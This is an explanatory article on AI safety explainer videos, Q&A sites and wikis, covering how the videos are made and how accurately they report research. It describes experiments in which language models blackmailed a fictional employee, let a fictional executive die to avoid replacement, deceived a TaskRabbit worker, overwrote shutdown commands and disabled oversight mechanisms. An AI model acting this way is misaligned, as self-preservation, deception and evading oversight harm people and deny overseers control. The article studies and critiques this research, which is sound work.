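# Explainer videos, question-and-answer sites and interactive web tools for learning AI safety

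## What informal AI safety courseware is and what it tries to explain

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Much of its teaching happens outside universities, on YouTube, question-and-answer sites, wikis and interactive web pages that anyone can open without signing up. Most of this material covers alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and what might happen if systems far more capable than people pursued other goals. Individual presenters, volunteer teams, research organisations and large educational channels all produce it.

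A newcomer might start with *AI "stop button" problem* (2017), a video in which Robert Miles, a British science communicator, explains why it is hard to give a general AI an off switch. If they then wonder why a machine would resist being switched off, they can ask on aisafety.info, a question-and-answer site that Miles started. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the site's chatbot returns a human-written answer if the site has one and otherwise generates an answer from a collection of AI safety texts, with links to the sources. The newcomer might next try an interactive page on neural networks, where they can change the input to a small network and watch the output change. They might then join a reading group. The University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI seminar group* advertised weekly meetings with a short presentation of a technical paper followed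 by questions and discussion. The University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI* notice announced a talk by Miles, "known from Computerphile and his own YouTube channel", for the launch of a Cambridge meetup series.

Many viewers watch the videos and go no further. In *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Miles said that a lot of people enjoyed the videos and would like to do more, "but nothing immediately presents itself". Several of the projects below began as attempts to offer those people a next step.

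### Definition and types

Informal courseware is teaching material with no enrolment, assessment or fixed syllabus of its own. People use it outside a formal course or alongside one. Because viewers don't enrol, the maker of a video sees a view count and some comments but has little idea who is learning. There is also no assessment, so a viewer can enjoy a video but misunderstand it without either the viewer or the maker finding out. Each piece has to work for someone who has seen none of the others, because there is no syllabus.

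That last condition is hard to meet. When the aisafety.info team invited comments in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, one commenter tried reading the introduction as a newcomer would and objected to its opening claim that AI systems had grown increasingly capable, asking, "Capable of what? What kind of systems?" An editor agreed, but said that text that leaves no gaps in its reasoning soon grows too long to serve as an overview.

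Informal courseware is easy to distinguish from formal teaching in principle. Cambridge's AI Safety Fundamentals course, which Miles recommends to newcomers in *Interview w/ Rob Miles*, is formal because it has participants and a syllabus, but a video that the course assigns still counts as informal courseware.

Informal courseware comes in six types, which differ mainly in what the learner does. The viewer of a video follows its order and pace. On a question-and-answer site, the learner supplies the question, which helps people with a particular doubt more than those who do not yet know what to ask. A concept wiki gives each idea its own page, with links to the ideas it depends on. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, for instance, introduces its topic through a traveller who finds a vast structure of pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet and can tell that someone built it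 for a purpose without knowing what the purpose is.

Interactive explainers are essays with diagrams that the reader can operate. Model explorers such as Neuronpedia let visitors search the internal workings of real language models. Data and scenario sites either chart AI progress or, like *AI 2027*, present a story with specific dates about where it might lead. Many projects mix these types. The slides for AISafety.info's *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023) show that by April 2023 the project behind the site consisted of a chat-server bot, a library of written answers, a search tool and a chatbot.

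These formats may have more influence than their reputation suggests. Miles argued on Clearer Thinking that people name the most respectable source they can get away with, so someone who watched a video about a book will cite the book. If so, the sources people name in conversation overstate the influence of books and understate that of videos. Miles had no data for this and, as a video maker, has an interest in believing it, but the habit is familiar enough to make the claim plausible.

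### The arguments

Four ideas take up most of the teaching, and they build on one another.

A misspecified goal is an instruction that does not capture what its author wanted. Suppose a designer wants a clean room and rewards a cleaning robot for every minute its camera shows no dirt. The robot can earn the same reward with less work by covering the lens. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term specification gaming for such cases, where the specification has a flaw that the designers did not foresee.

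A system can also go wrong when its specification is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. The usual example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player dodges enemies to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and posted the results on the *Goal Misgeneralization* website. In those levels, getting the coin and running to the right-hand end earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favour the first goal over the second. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end of the level.

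The researchers call their videos cherry-picked, so the clips show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2022) reported the first explicit experimental demonstrations of the effect and contrasted it with the more familiar failure in which an agent in a new situation does nothing sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, which worries people who expect AI systems to become very skilled. Explainers of the idea can be hard for beginners to follow. AISafety.info's *What is goal misgeneralization?* uses the abbreviation OOD ("out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data) and includes a comparison with inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring goals from behaviour.

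Instrumental convergence is the argument that very different goals give a capable agent the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence?* uses the best-known illustration, a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named five things that such a machine would probably pursue: its own survival, the preservation of its goal, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A machine for curing cancer would have similar reasons to pursue them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the argument as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine might therefore resist being switched off without any fear of death, because it cannot finish its task while it is off.

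AISafety.info then concludes that any AI that pursues goals will try to take over the world unless something about it is changed. The five subgoals alone do not establish this. An agent has some reason to acquire resources that help with its goal, but whether it would try to take everything depends on how single-mindedly it pursues that goal, what else it values and what it would risk by trying.

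Philosophers also dispute individual items on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a peer-reviewed paper, rejects the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. The paper argues that if an agent drops its paperclip goal at noon, it is not failing to pursue any goal it has a minute later, so the change was not irrational. A defender can reply that the agent makes its choice before noon, while it still wants paperclips and can foresee that dropping the goal will lead to fewer of them. Even if the objection succeeds, the other four subgoals remain.

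An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. On Clearer Thinking, Miles explained how a faulty goal could lead to one by comparing two kinds of system. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays the board game Go far better than any person, but it deals only with the board. Its opponent can lose only a game, and anyone who dislikes the result can turn the program off. A general system that acts in the world at large would plan around its off switch and the people trying to use it, much as AlphaGo plans around its opponent's stones. People might be unable to go back and correct an error in such a system's goal.

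This subject is narrower than AI safety as a whole. AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* limits the site to extinction-scale dangers from future systems that can outsmart people and act against their designers' intentions. That leaves out the deliberate use of AI to do harm, as well as smaller-scale risks, many of which the site's editors grant are significant. A learner who read nothing else could easily mistake this subject for all of AI safety.

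Researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone can accept the CoinRun result and agree that an off switch is an obstacle to a goal-directed machine, yet still expect engineers to find and fix such faults before any system can do irreversible damage. Liron Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, puts Miles's estimate of the chance of doom between 10% and 90%, depending heavily on how humanity responds. The AISafety.info team has committed to representing all the major positions where the field disagrees. But that field is AI safety research, and people who enter it have usually already decided that the risk is serious. Most prominent doubters are outside it, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, whom the host dismisses as "just super confused and confusing" in a summary of *Interview w/ Rob Miles*.

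### A short chronology

The arguments are older than the explainers. *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki, traces the paperclip example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom and the argument about shared subgoals to Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, opened in April 2013. Miles had studied computer science at the University of Nottingham, according to the podcast host Soroush Pour, and made his first videos for the channel. His name first appears in TheTVDB's episode list for *Computerphile* on 22 July 2014, next to an explanation of public key cryptography. A video on AI as optimisation followed that September. Shapira says that Miles left a PhD in 2011 to work entirely on AI safety communication, but the cryptography video suggests a more gradual change.

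Later projects took their mascot from *Deadly Truth of General AI?*, a video released on 17 June 2015. TheTVDB lists it as eight minutes long and describes its subject as a "deadly stamp collector", an example meant to show the danger of assuming that a general AI would think like a person. According to TheTVDB, Miles began a Computerphile series on AI safety research on 28 February 2017 with *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code*, and the stop button video followed three days later. By 2021 Miles also had his own channel, funded by viewers' donations and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Miles said on Clearer Thinking that this funding let him care more about quality than views.

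Written and interactive formats developed in the same years. Arbital was a concept wiki of the mid-2010s, and its *Instrumental convergence* text now also appears on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong. Distill, a machine learning journal with interactive diagrams, published from 2017 to 2021.

The Stampy project, named after the stamp collector, began in about 2020, though the evidence for that date is indirect. A 2023 funding application, AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, credits an organiser called plex with holding the project together for two and a half years. In May 2021 Miles described a new Discord server where volunteers answered questions that a bot had collected from YouTube comments. This work led to aisafety.info, which had 280 answers online at its soft launch in 2023.

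From 2025, organisations with budgets and paid staff took a larger part in making videos. The careers charity 80,000 Hours started a channel called AI in Context that year, and the mainstream educational channel Crash Course ran a series on the future of AI, beginning with *The History of AI Explained* (2025). Petr Lebedev, the science communication lead at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, made the long film announced in *New video from Palisade Research*. The film explains what people mean when they say that modern AI systems are "grown" rather than programmed. Stampy's AI Safety Info, meanwhile, was short of money. *Keep Stampy Alive*, its fundraising appeal, described a skeleton crew spending $6,000 a month, half the usual rate, and had raised $395 of its $40,000 goal.

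### Three questions

Anyone who teaches with these materials or funds them needs to know whether they are accurate, whether people learn from them, and what they lead people to do. Even an accurate video can leave viewers feeling that they understand the subject when they don't, and viewers who do understand an argument may act on it in a way its maker never wanted. The AISafety.info team listed an example of the second problem among the ways its project could fail. Readers might come away convinced that AI is very powerful but not that alignment is hard, and some of them might then decide to help build AI faster.

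## How alignment explainer videos are made and distributed

An alignment video's accuracy depends partly on who writes the script, who checks it and what the makers change after release to attract viewers. The main channels handle these steps very differently.

### The main channels

On his own channel, Robert Miles talks to the camera about a concept or a research paper, which suits viewers willing to follow an argument without a story. *Robert Miles AI Safety*, a listing of the channel's videos, includes an 18-minute introduction to the field and a 2025 career advice video of nearly 24 minutes. According to *Media channels*, a directory updated in March 2026, his channel is the most popular one for AI safety education.

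Rational Animations makes animated essays, some on quite technical subjects. Its head writer, who posts under the name Writer, announced two in July 2025. One was about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. The other explained step by step how misaligned AI "personas" might lead to human extinction.

Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd, who run AI in Context for 80,000 Hours, said in their launch post that they wanted to reach thoughtful people who had been following AI lightly and hadn't made up their minds. Floyd, a former actor, presents cinematic videos of roughly 35 to 40 minutes. The first retold the *AI 2027* scenario. The second was about Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that began posting Nazi material and calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. That video won a Webby award, according to Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours.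 The third, from early 2026, dramatises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

Drew Spartz's channel, Species, also addresses a general audience, but with shorter films and more alarming titles. Social Discovery's *Species*, a page of channel statistics, lists an average video length of 18 minutes and an average of one video every 28 days over the year to May 2026. The newest video it lists is "The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War - A Realistic Scenario". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that Spartz had recently moved away from covering the AI industry and towards telling stories, including some about how superhuman AI might take over.

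Besides these four, there are many smaller or more occasional makers. Chana Messinger's *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (2025) lists Siliconversations, which uses stick figures; the physics YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan; and several people who post short explanations on TikTok. Petr Lebedev of Palisade Research used to write and produce for the science channel Veritasium. His long film of February 2026 gives more background than most, and *New video from Palisade Research* describes it as trying not to feel like typical "AI safety comms". French-language channels include Science4All and Monsieur Phi.

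### Choosing a story and writing the script

AI in Context published a detailed retrospective on its first two films. The first took about nine weeks and about 450 hours of staff time. The second took about eleven weeks and, the team assumes, about as many hours. The team starts with a running document of dozens of possible topics and looks for stories to which it can attach technical points. For the best candidates, it drafts titles, an opening hook, the main plot turns and the case for and against making the film. The Grok incident qualified because it was grim, funny and already in the news. It also gave 80,000 Hours "an excuse to talk about loss of control", jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and the race between AI companies.

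Messinger and Floyd opened the channel with a story because they thought strangers would watch one before they had any reason to trust the presenter, whereas a video on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on existing trust. That is a plausible way to attract viewers. But viewers of a scenario have to accept a long run of events, and it is hard to tell which of them the conclusion depends on. A sceptical viewer can more easily find the premise they reject in an argument, because its premises are stated.

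The third film tried to do both. 80,000 Hours wanted to go through a whole argument for existential risk at least once, so the team adapted the book's fictional scenario and explained the reasoning around it. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, and the film also features people with other views of the book, including a sitting US congressman and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. One commenter could not see how the AI in the story held back its competitors, or why it behaved as it did in the extinction scenes. Another suspected that the film was too technical for a general audience and asked whether anyone had tested it on viewers.

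Scripting takes three to four weeks, and the team calls it the biggest obstacle to making more videos. Messinger said it takes a long time to find the structure, the takeaways and "a good emotional arc". The scripts of both early films were still changing at the last minute, which led to reshoots and extra voiceover. Late rewriting seems to be normal in science video, though it means fewer people read the new lines before filming. George Zaidan, a science presenter, told an MIT class in 2015 that a script usually went through four to twelve revisions, and that rewriting could continue until five minutes before the shoot.

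Hiring more staff has eased the problem but not solved it. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reported that the video team had doubled its core staff to four in late 2025. The team then planned to have Floyd, the director Phoebe Brooks and an outside writer work on separate scripts at the same time. In May 2026, Koehler was advertising for someone to write alongside Floyd, who was still the primary scriptwriter.

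Scripts can also become less accurate when they replace technical terms with ordinary words. At a gathering of video creators in Berkeley, Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, advised them to avoid terms like "mesa-optimizers" (trained systems that pursue goals of their own). "Those words don't mean anything to them," Ladish said of the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The advice is sound, but specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation both easily become "the AI wanted the wrong thing", which hides the difference between them.

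### Review, filming and editing

AI in Context shows its scripts to colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers, and gets the advisers' approval again before launch. For the third film, the advisers were Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, and Alex Lawsen. Advisers can catch a misdescribed experiment or a claim stronger than its source supports, but those who share the makers' general view of the risk are less likely to question its premises.

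The main filming takes two or three days in a rented studio, with a hired crew for camera, lighting and sound. Mistakes are harder to fix after that. If Floyd has said something wrong on camera, the team has to cut the sentence, cover it with new narration or film it again.

Editing and launch preparation take about four and a half weeks. One round of feedback can bring more than 200 comments, from "this cut feels fast" to suggestions to reshoot a whole section. Many of these comments must concern pacing and visuals, so the number alone does not show how carefully the content was checked. The team also keeps separate versions for internal feedback, graphics and outside review, so someone has to copy each correction into the others.

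Cutting material can also introduce errors. For the Grok film, the team trimmed parts of the story and left out many counterarguments, and 80,000 Hours asked viewers whether it had got the depth right. Even if every remaining sentence is true, the film as a whole can leave a stronger impression than the evidence supports, and a reviewer who checks the sentences one at a time will miss this. The short clips that the team cuts for other platforms carry the same risk, since they leave out even more.

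At Rational Animations, scripts and storyboards go through multiple rounds of feedback, according to Writer. Checking storyboards makes sense because fixing a mistake there takes much less work than fixing a finished scene. The channel has also sought outside help. *Rational Animations' Script Writing Contest* (Writer, 2022) offered $5,000 for a script of up to 2,500 words, which nine animators or a studio would then turn into a video. *RA bounty looking for feedback on screenplay about AI risk* (Rational Animations) sought criticism of a comic screenplay about AI going wrong. It promised $500 for criticism that made the writers redo at least two episodes, and $100 for smaller improvements to the story's "credibility or entertainment value". Paying outsiders for criticism is a good way to find faults the team would miss, although the $100 could also go to suggestions that only made the story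 more entertaining.

Some reviewers have a stake in the message. Arthur Frost, a writer for Rational Animations, wrote the channel's May 2025 video on the future of AI progress with Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI. The channel credited ControlAI with "extensive feedback and rounds of iteration". A campaign group may know the subject well and check the video carefully, but it has less reason to ask for qualifications that weaken its case.

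Mistakes have got through this process too. Writer has conceded an "honest mistake" about the universal approximation theorem, a result on what neural networks can represent, and a line that was outdated by release because the Chinese company DeepSeek had joined the top AI labs. Commenters raised both after the videos were out. Checking the script against the news in the week before release could have caught the DeepSeek line. The theorem mistake was harder to prevent because the script's main author still disagreed that it was wrong, and more feedback does not help much when an author and a reviewer cannot agree on what counts as an error.

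Other makers leave more of the checking to viewers. In a description of a takeover film, reposted in American Conservative University's *What You Would See During an AI Takeover*, Spartz says the film took months to finish and links to a document of detailed sources, so doubtful viewers can at least trace its claims. At the other extreme, one applicant on the funding site Manifund had published 15 videos in about two weeks while doing all the research, scripting, editing and thumbnails alone, so nobody else could catch mistakes before the videos reached viewers.

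### Titles, thumbnails and watch time

Most viewers find a video because YouTube recommends it, and they decide whether to click based on its title and thumbnail. YouTube shows a video more often when people click on it and then keep watching. Endorsements seem to matter less. The popular science presenter Hank Green urged viewers to watch the Grok film twice, but AI in Context saw no clear effect on the film's views.

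YouTube also lets creators test titles and thumbnails. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a creator can upload up to three versions, which YouTube shows to different viewers at the same time for up to two weeks. The version with the most watch time per display wins, as PPC Land's *YouTube expands A/B testing to include titles alongside thumbnails* explains. Suppose YouTube displays each of two titles 1,000 times. If the first gets 80 clicks and those viewers watch for five minutes on average, its total is 400 minutes. If the second gets 50 clicks but its viewers watch for ten minutes on average, it wins with 500 minutes.

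This rule penalizes crude clickbait, because viewers who feel cheated leave. It doesn't penalize a misleading title if the viewers it attracts stay. It also makes no distinction between viewers who stay because they are learning and those who stay because they are frightened.

The 80,000 Hours team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after launch, according to its account of thumbnail testing. Someone checks the results almost continuously for the first few days. The team also changes titles, usually at a different time so that it can tell which change made the difference. Large text works well, and the team was surprised to find that graphs do too. Showing the host's face helps only sometimes. Staff find it hard to predict which thumbnail will do best, and when they once tested thumbnails in paid advertisements before launch, the results did not match those after launch.

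Each test runs for about six hours, when the figures have usually settled, and the team drops a clear loser without waiting for statistical significance. This is reasonable when most views come early, but with dozens of versions and short tests, some will win by luck. YouTube also warns that early viewers are more likely to know the channel already, so the version that wins on launch day may not be the one newcomers would choose.

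AI in Context credits the success of its first film to its story, strong opening, cinematic look and emotional ending. It suspects that the Grok film did less well partly because its second half "trails off". Spartz similarly told the creators in Berkeley that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

Strong openings probably matter, since a viewer who leaves in the first minute adds almost nothing to watch time. The case for endings is weaker. People watched 29% of the first film on average, so at most about 29% of viewings can have run from start to finish. The Grok film, whose ending was supposedly weaker, averaged 35% and also drew more clicks each time YouTube showed it. A moving ending may lead people to share a film, and the first film did get more of its traffic from outside YouTube, but that was only 4%, too little to explain the threefold difference in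 views. Comparing two films on different topics can't show which ingredient mattered. The low average does affect accuracy, because most of the audience will miss a caveat in the last ten minutes.

Retitling a video can change what it appears to claim. Spartz made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then found another detail deep in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and by his account the video became a hit. It appears to be the one on Social Discovery's list titled "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown".

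At AI in Context, technical advisers approve a video before launch, but the team keeps rewriting its title for days or weeks afterwards. Far more people see the title than watch the video, and for those who never click, it may be the only claim they take in. An adviser could check the later titles too with little extra effort.

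## How accurate the videos are and how they age

Viewers can check a claim in a video or its title by finding the source and comparing how strongly each states the claim, since "sometimes" and "in one test" easily become "will". They can also list the conditions that the video-maker dropped and check the date, because a claim about what AI systems do may describe models that hardly anyone still uses.

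A well-known story about GPT-4 shows why the conditions matter. In the popular version, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. The source is the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in 2023, which does describe an attempt to hire and deceive a worker. But *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, points out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model could not do. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher hinted that the model should lie. The story is also about an old model, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

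### The "murder" title

Drew Spartz's retitled video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment is worth checking closely because it has 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It is easy to check because a viewer's blog post, Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), reproduces the whole narration, and Spartz links to a list of sources with a timestamp for each claim.

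Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. In the main scenario, the model found in a company's email that an employee who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The Fortune article *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the employee in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. In a more extreme scenario, an executive's life was in danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most models took actions that led to the executive's death when they faced replacement and their goal conflicted with the executive's plans.

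Spartz gets these numbers right. According to the narration, Claude and Gemini resorted to blackmail "over 95% of the time" and other models around 80%. It also mentions that telling Claude not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its rate from 96% to 37%.

The claims about the setup are much less accurate. Spartz says that the researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail, that they "didn't bias the models in any way" and that the prompts were "totally neutral". Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but Anthropic's researchers wrote, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". They added that real deployments usually offer more options, so a model would be more likely to raise the problem with its users or find another way. Spartz changed the video's title from the blackmail scenario to the emergency one, which the researchers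 called "extremely contrived" and thought even less probable.

Spartz's own sources contradict the claim of neutrality. The list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, cites several pages of Anthropic's appendix to support that claim. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the study's researchers admit in its supplementary material, apparently the same document, that the scenario ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The first item on Spartz's list is a Fortune (2025) news story that calls an earlier version of the test "fictional and highly contrived". For the line about murder, the list cites a Newsweek article rather than the paper.

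The narration also suggests that the prompts mattered. Spartz says that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 96% of the time, but later says the rate was 6.5% when it believed it was in a test and 55% when it believed the scenario was real. No mixture of 6.5% and 55% comes to 96%, so the figures must come from different versions of the experiment. Spartz doesn't explain this, so a viewer can't tell which figure to remember.

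The title "An AI Literally Attempted Murder" reads like news of a real event, but the person in danger was fictional. Spartz could defend the word "murder" by saying that someone would have died if the alert had been real, and that the model had no guarantee the alert was fake. That would justify discussing the result in the video, but not the title. The old title was also wrong, though less so, because the blackmail target was an invented employee, not a researcher.

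The video has also aged in two ways. Spartz tells viewers that these are "the very same models that you use today", which is no longer true, and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026). But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and the researchers warn that such training can fix the test result without fixing the underlying problem. In unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic never trained on those scenarios. A new video announcing that Anthropic had solved the problem would therefore also be inaccurate.

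The video's explanation has aged worse than its numbers. Spartz says that training rewards models for high scores, that cheating can raise a score, and that smarter models cheat better. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude's training had encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in that training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When the model had to act on its own in a dilemma, it fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. Spartz could not have known this in 2025, but Anthropic's researchers say they did not know the cause at first either, so Spartz was presenting a guess as an explanation. Their finding covers only Claude, and other companies' models may have blackmailed for other reasons.

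### The AI 2027 film

AI in Context released Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* on 9 July 2025. It retells *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. The film's source is obvious, and its title gives no date. Critics object to how strong the film makes the forecast seem and to what it leaves out.

One critic wrote that the forecast depends heavily on its authors' intuitions, so a viewer who doesn't share them has no particular reason to accept its conclusions. The scenario comes with a mathematical model of how fast AI will progress, but earlier critics found that the model's design largely determined its results, whatever data went in. The forecast also extends a graph from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, without stressing METR's own caveats. The authors present 2027 as a plausible year, not as their central estimate.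 The first critic doubted that viewers finish the film knowing that the forecast is partly guesswork.

The same critic objected that the film makes the scenario's assumptions look like the majority view among experts. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

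Others complained that the film tells a story without making an argument, and one suggested that a story requires more trust from viewers than an argument does. Another critic showed the film to acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more hype and doom.

At launch, the producers said they wanted the film to convey that superintelligence is plausible, that it might come soon, that it might largely determine how the coming decades go, and that things are not on track to go well. All four points could be true even if every date in *AI 2027* were wrong, so using the scenario to illustrate them is fair. But an illustration gives viewers little reason to believe the points if they don't already. In its retrospective, the team acknowledged that viewers had found the film too speculative and that a critic had faulted it for making no argument. Its third film does make an argument, which suggests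 that the team took at least the second complaint seriously.

Progress since 2025 has weakened the objections about speed. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted that the "stumbling" AI agents of mid-2025 could become great by the end of that year, and cited AI's long history of broken promises, including driverless cars. His doubt covered a period of about six months, so later progress does not prove it wrong. But METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Extending the graph now looks more reasonable than the critics allowed, and many of the experts in the survey would probably answer differently today.

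The complaints about what the film told its viewers still stand. Whether or not the forecast comes true, it was partly a matter of judgement in July 2025. Most experts did not share its assumptions then, even if events are now moving towards them. Including a sentence on each point in the film would have fixed the problem.

### The stamp collector

Robert Miles's stamp collector needs a slightly different check because it is a thought experiment with no reported result. Miles imagines a machine with an internet connection whose only goal is to collect stamps. It predicts the outcome of every message it could send, then sends whatever leads to the most stamps. At first it might buy stamps online. A more capable version would find plans that produce more stamps and do terrible damage, because nothing in its procedure counts harm to people against a plan.

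This thought experiment quickly teaches viewers that a machine needs no malice to be dangerous and that making it more intelligent doesn't give it better goals. It also clearly assumes that the machine has one fixed goal and predicts the world extremely well, so a viewer who doubts the conclusion can ask whether real systems are like that.

Language models are mostly unlike the stamp collector. Developers train a model to predict an enormous amount of human writing and then to behave as an assistant, without writing a goal into it. What the model does depends heavily on the prompt. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. The stamp collector would choose the same plan whatever it was called, but Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of their tests when the prompt gave the AI a name other than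 Claude.

A stamp-collecting AI would also ignore a request to leave people's private affairs alone, unless obeying brought in more stamps. Claude behaved differently from this single-minded maximiser. Its blackmail rate fell by more than half after such a request, though that is still a poor result for a direct instruction.

The stamp collector is dangerous because it is so unlike a person, whereas language models are dangerous partly because they resemble people. They learn from human writing, which is full of blackmail, lies and power struggles. It also includes a lot of science fiction about AI systems that turn on their makers, and Kutasov and colleagues think Claude probably learned from such stories how an AI is expected to behave. They tested the idea by training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories in which AI systems behave well.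 The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, but stories like these would not change what a stamp collector does.

The stamp collector example is more relevant to AI agents that work towards a goal over many steps. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and that "Nothing else matters", and some models disabled a mechanism for overseeing them. The researchers had to prompt this single-mindedness, but a careless user could do the same. Training by reward can also produce something like it unprompted, when the reward does not quite match what the designers want. A teacher can still use the stamp collector to explain why goals matter, as long as students also learn how developers make language models and why these models don't simply pursue one goal.

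### What simplification gains and loses

Simplifying a result gets people to pay attention to it, and researchers want that attention too. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, "results that are visceral enough to land with people". So Anthropic had designed the experiment partly to make a good story before Spartz covered it. Many of the 10 million views must have come from people who would never open a technical paper, and those viewers learned the true and useful fact that leading models have chosen blackmail in tests.

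A video can leave out DeepSeek-R1's exact blackmail rate of 79% without misleading anyone. An omission matters when the missing fact would change what a reasonable viewer concludes. For example, viewers who learn that the models had only two options will still think blackmail is bad behaviour, but they will be less inclined to expect it from the assistant on their phone.

Spartz's video most often loses accuracy by going from "a model can do this" to "models do this". An experiment with a contrived setup can show that a behaviour is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often the behaviour would happen elsewhere. A rate like 96% makes this harder to see, because it looks like a general frequency when it only measures how often the behaviour occurred in that setup.

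Videos have room for such conditions. "The researchers left the model only two choices, to fail or to do harm" takes about five seconds to say, in a video that runs for more than thirteen minutes. "This is its authors' best guess, and many experts disagree" takes no longer. Including such conditions would probably make a video less dramatic, since a viewer who knows that the researchers ruled out every other option will find the blackmail less shocking. Titles have less room, but "In a Test, AI Models Let a Man Die To Avoid Shutdown" would fit and still get plenty of clicks.

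If a video leaves out the experiment's conditions and says the prompts were neutral, viewers who later read Anthropic's own description have reason to distrust the rest of the video, including the parts that are right. Opponents of AI safety work can use the same discrepancy to dismiss the whole experiment.

A careful video maker can also repeat a source's overstatements. Anthropic's researchers wrote that the models "calculated" harmful behaviour "as the optimal path", and Spartz's account of models that know they are doing wrong is only slightly stronger. Summerfield and colleagues criticise this kind of language throughout research on scheming. They argue that people too readily read intentions into a model's written reasoning, and that researchers disagree on whether such reasoning shows what produced the behaviour. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes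 sign language, when researchers collected impressive anecdotes but did not measure how often the apes produced nonsense. They ask for better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

These three cases cannot establish an error rate for AI safety videos, because all three are unusually prominent. To estimate one, auditors could take a random sample of videos, list every factual claim and have two people check each claim separately. At least one of the checkers should doubt that AI poses an existential risk. The auditors would also have to count omissions, because counting only false statements would rate Spartz's video far too highly.

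### Dangers that are no longer hypothetical

Older explainers described many dangers that no system at the time could pose. Systems that could pose some of those dangers now exist, so a video can be out of date because it treats a current danger as hypothetical.

When Miles made the stop button video in 2017, resistance to being switched off was an argument about future machines. In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues report that the models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. Spartz says that AIs "will resist being shut down", which omits the "sometimes". Summerfield and colleagues also suggest a more mundane explanation for experiments of this kind, which is that the model wavers between two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems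 and to allow the shutdown. They compare this to a model that is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, which might waver in the same way without causing alarm. Even if this explanation is right, a system that sometimes disables its off switch is a practical problem.

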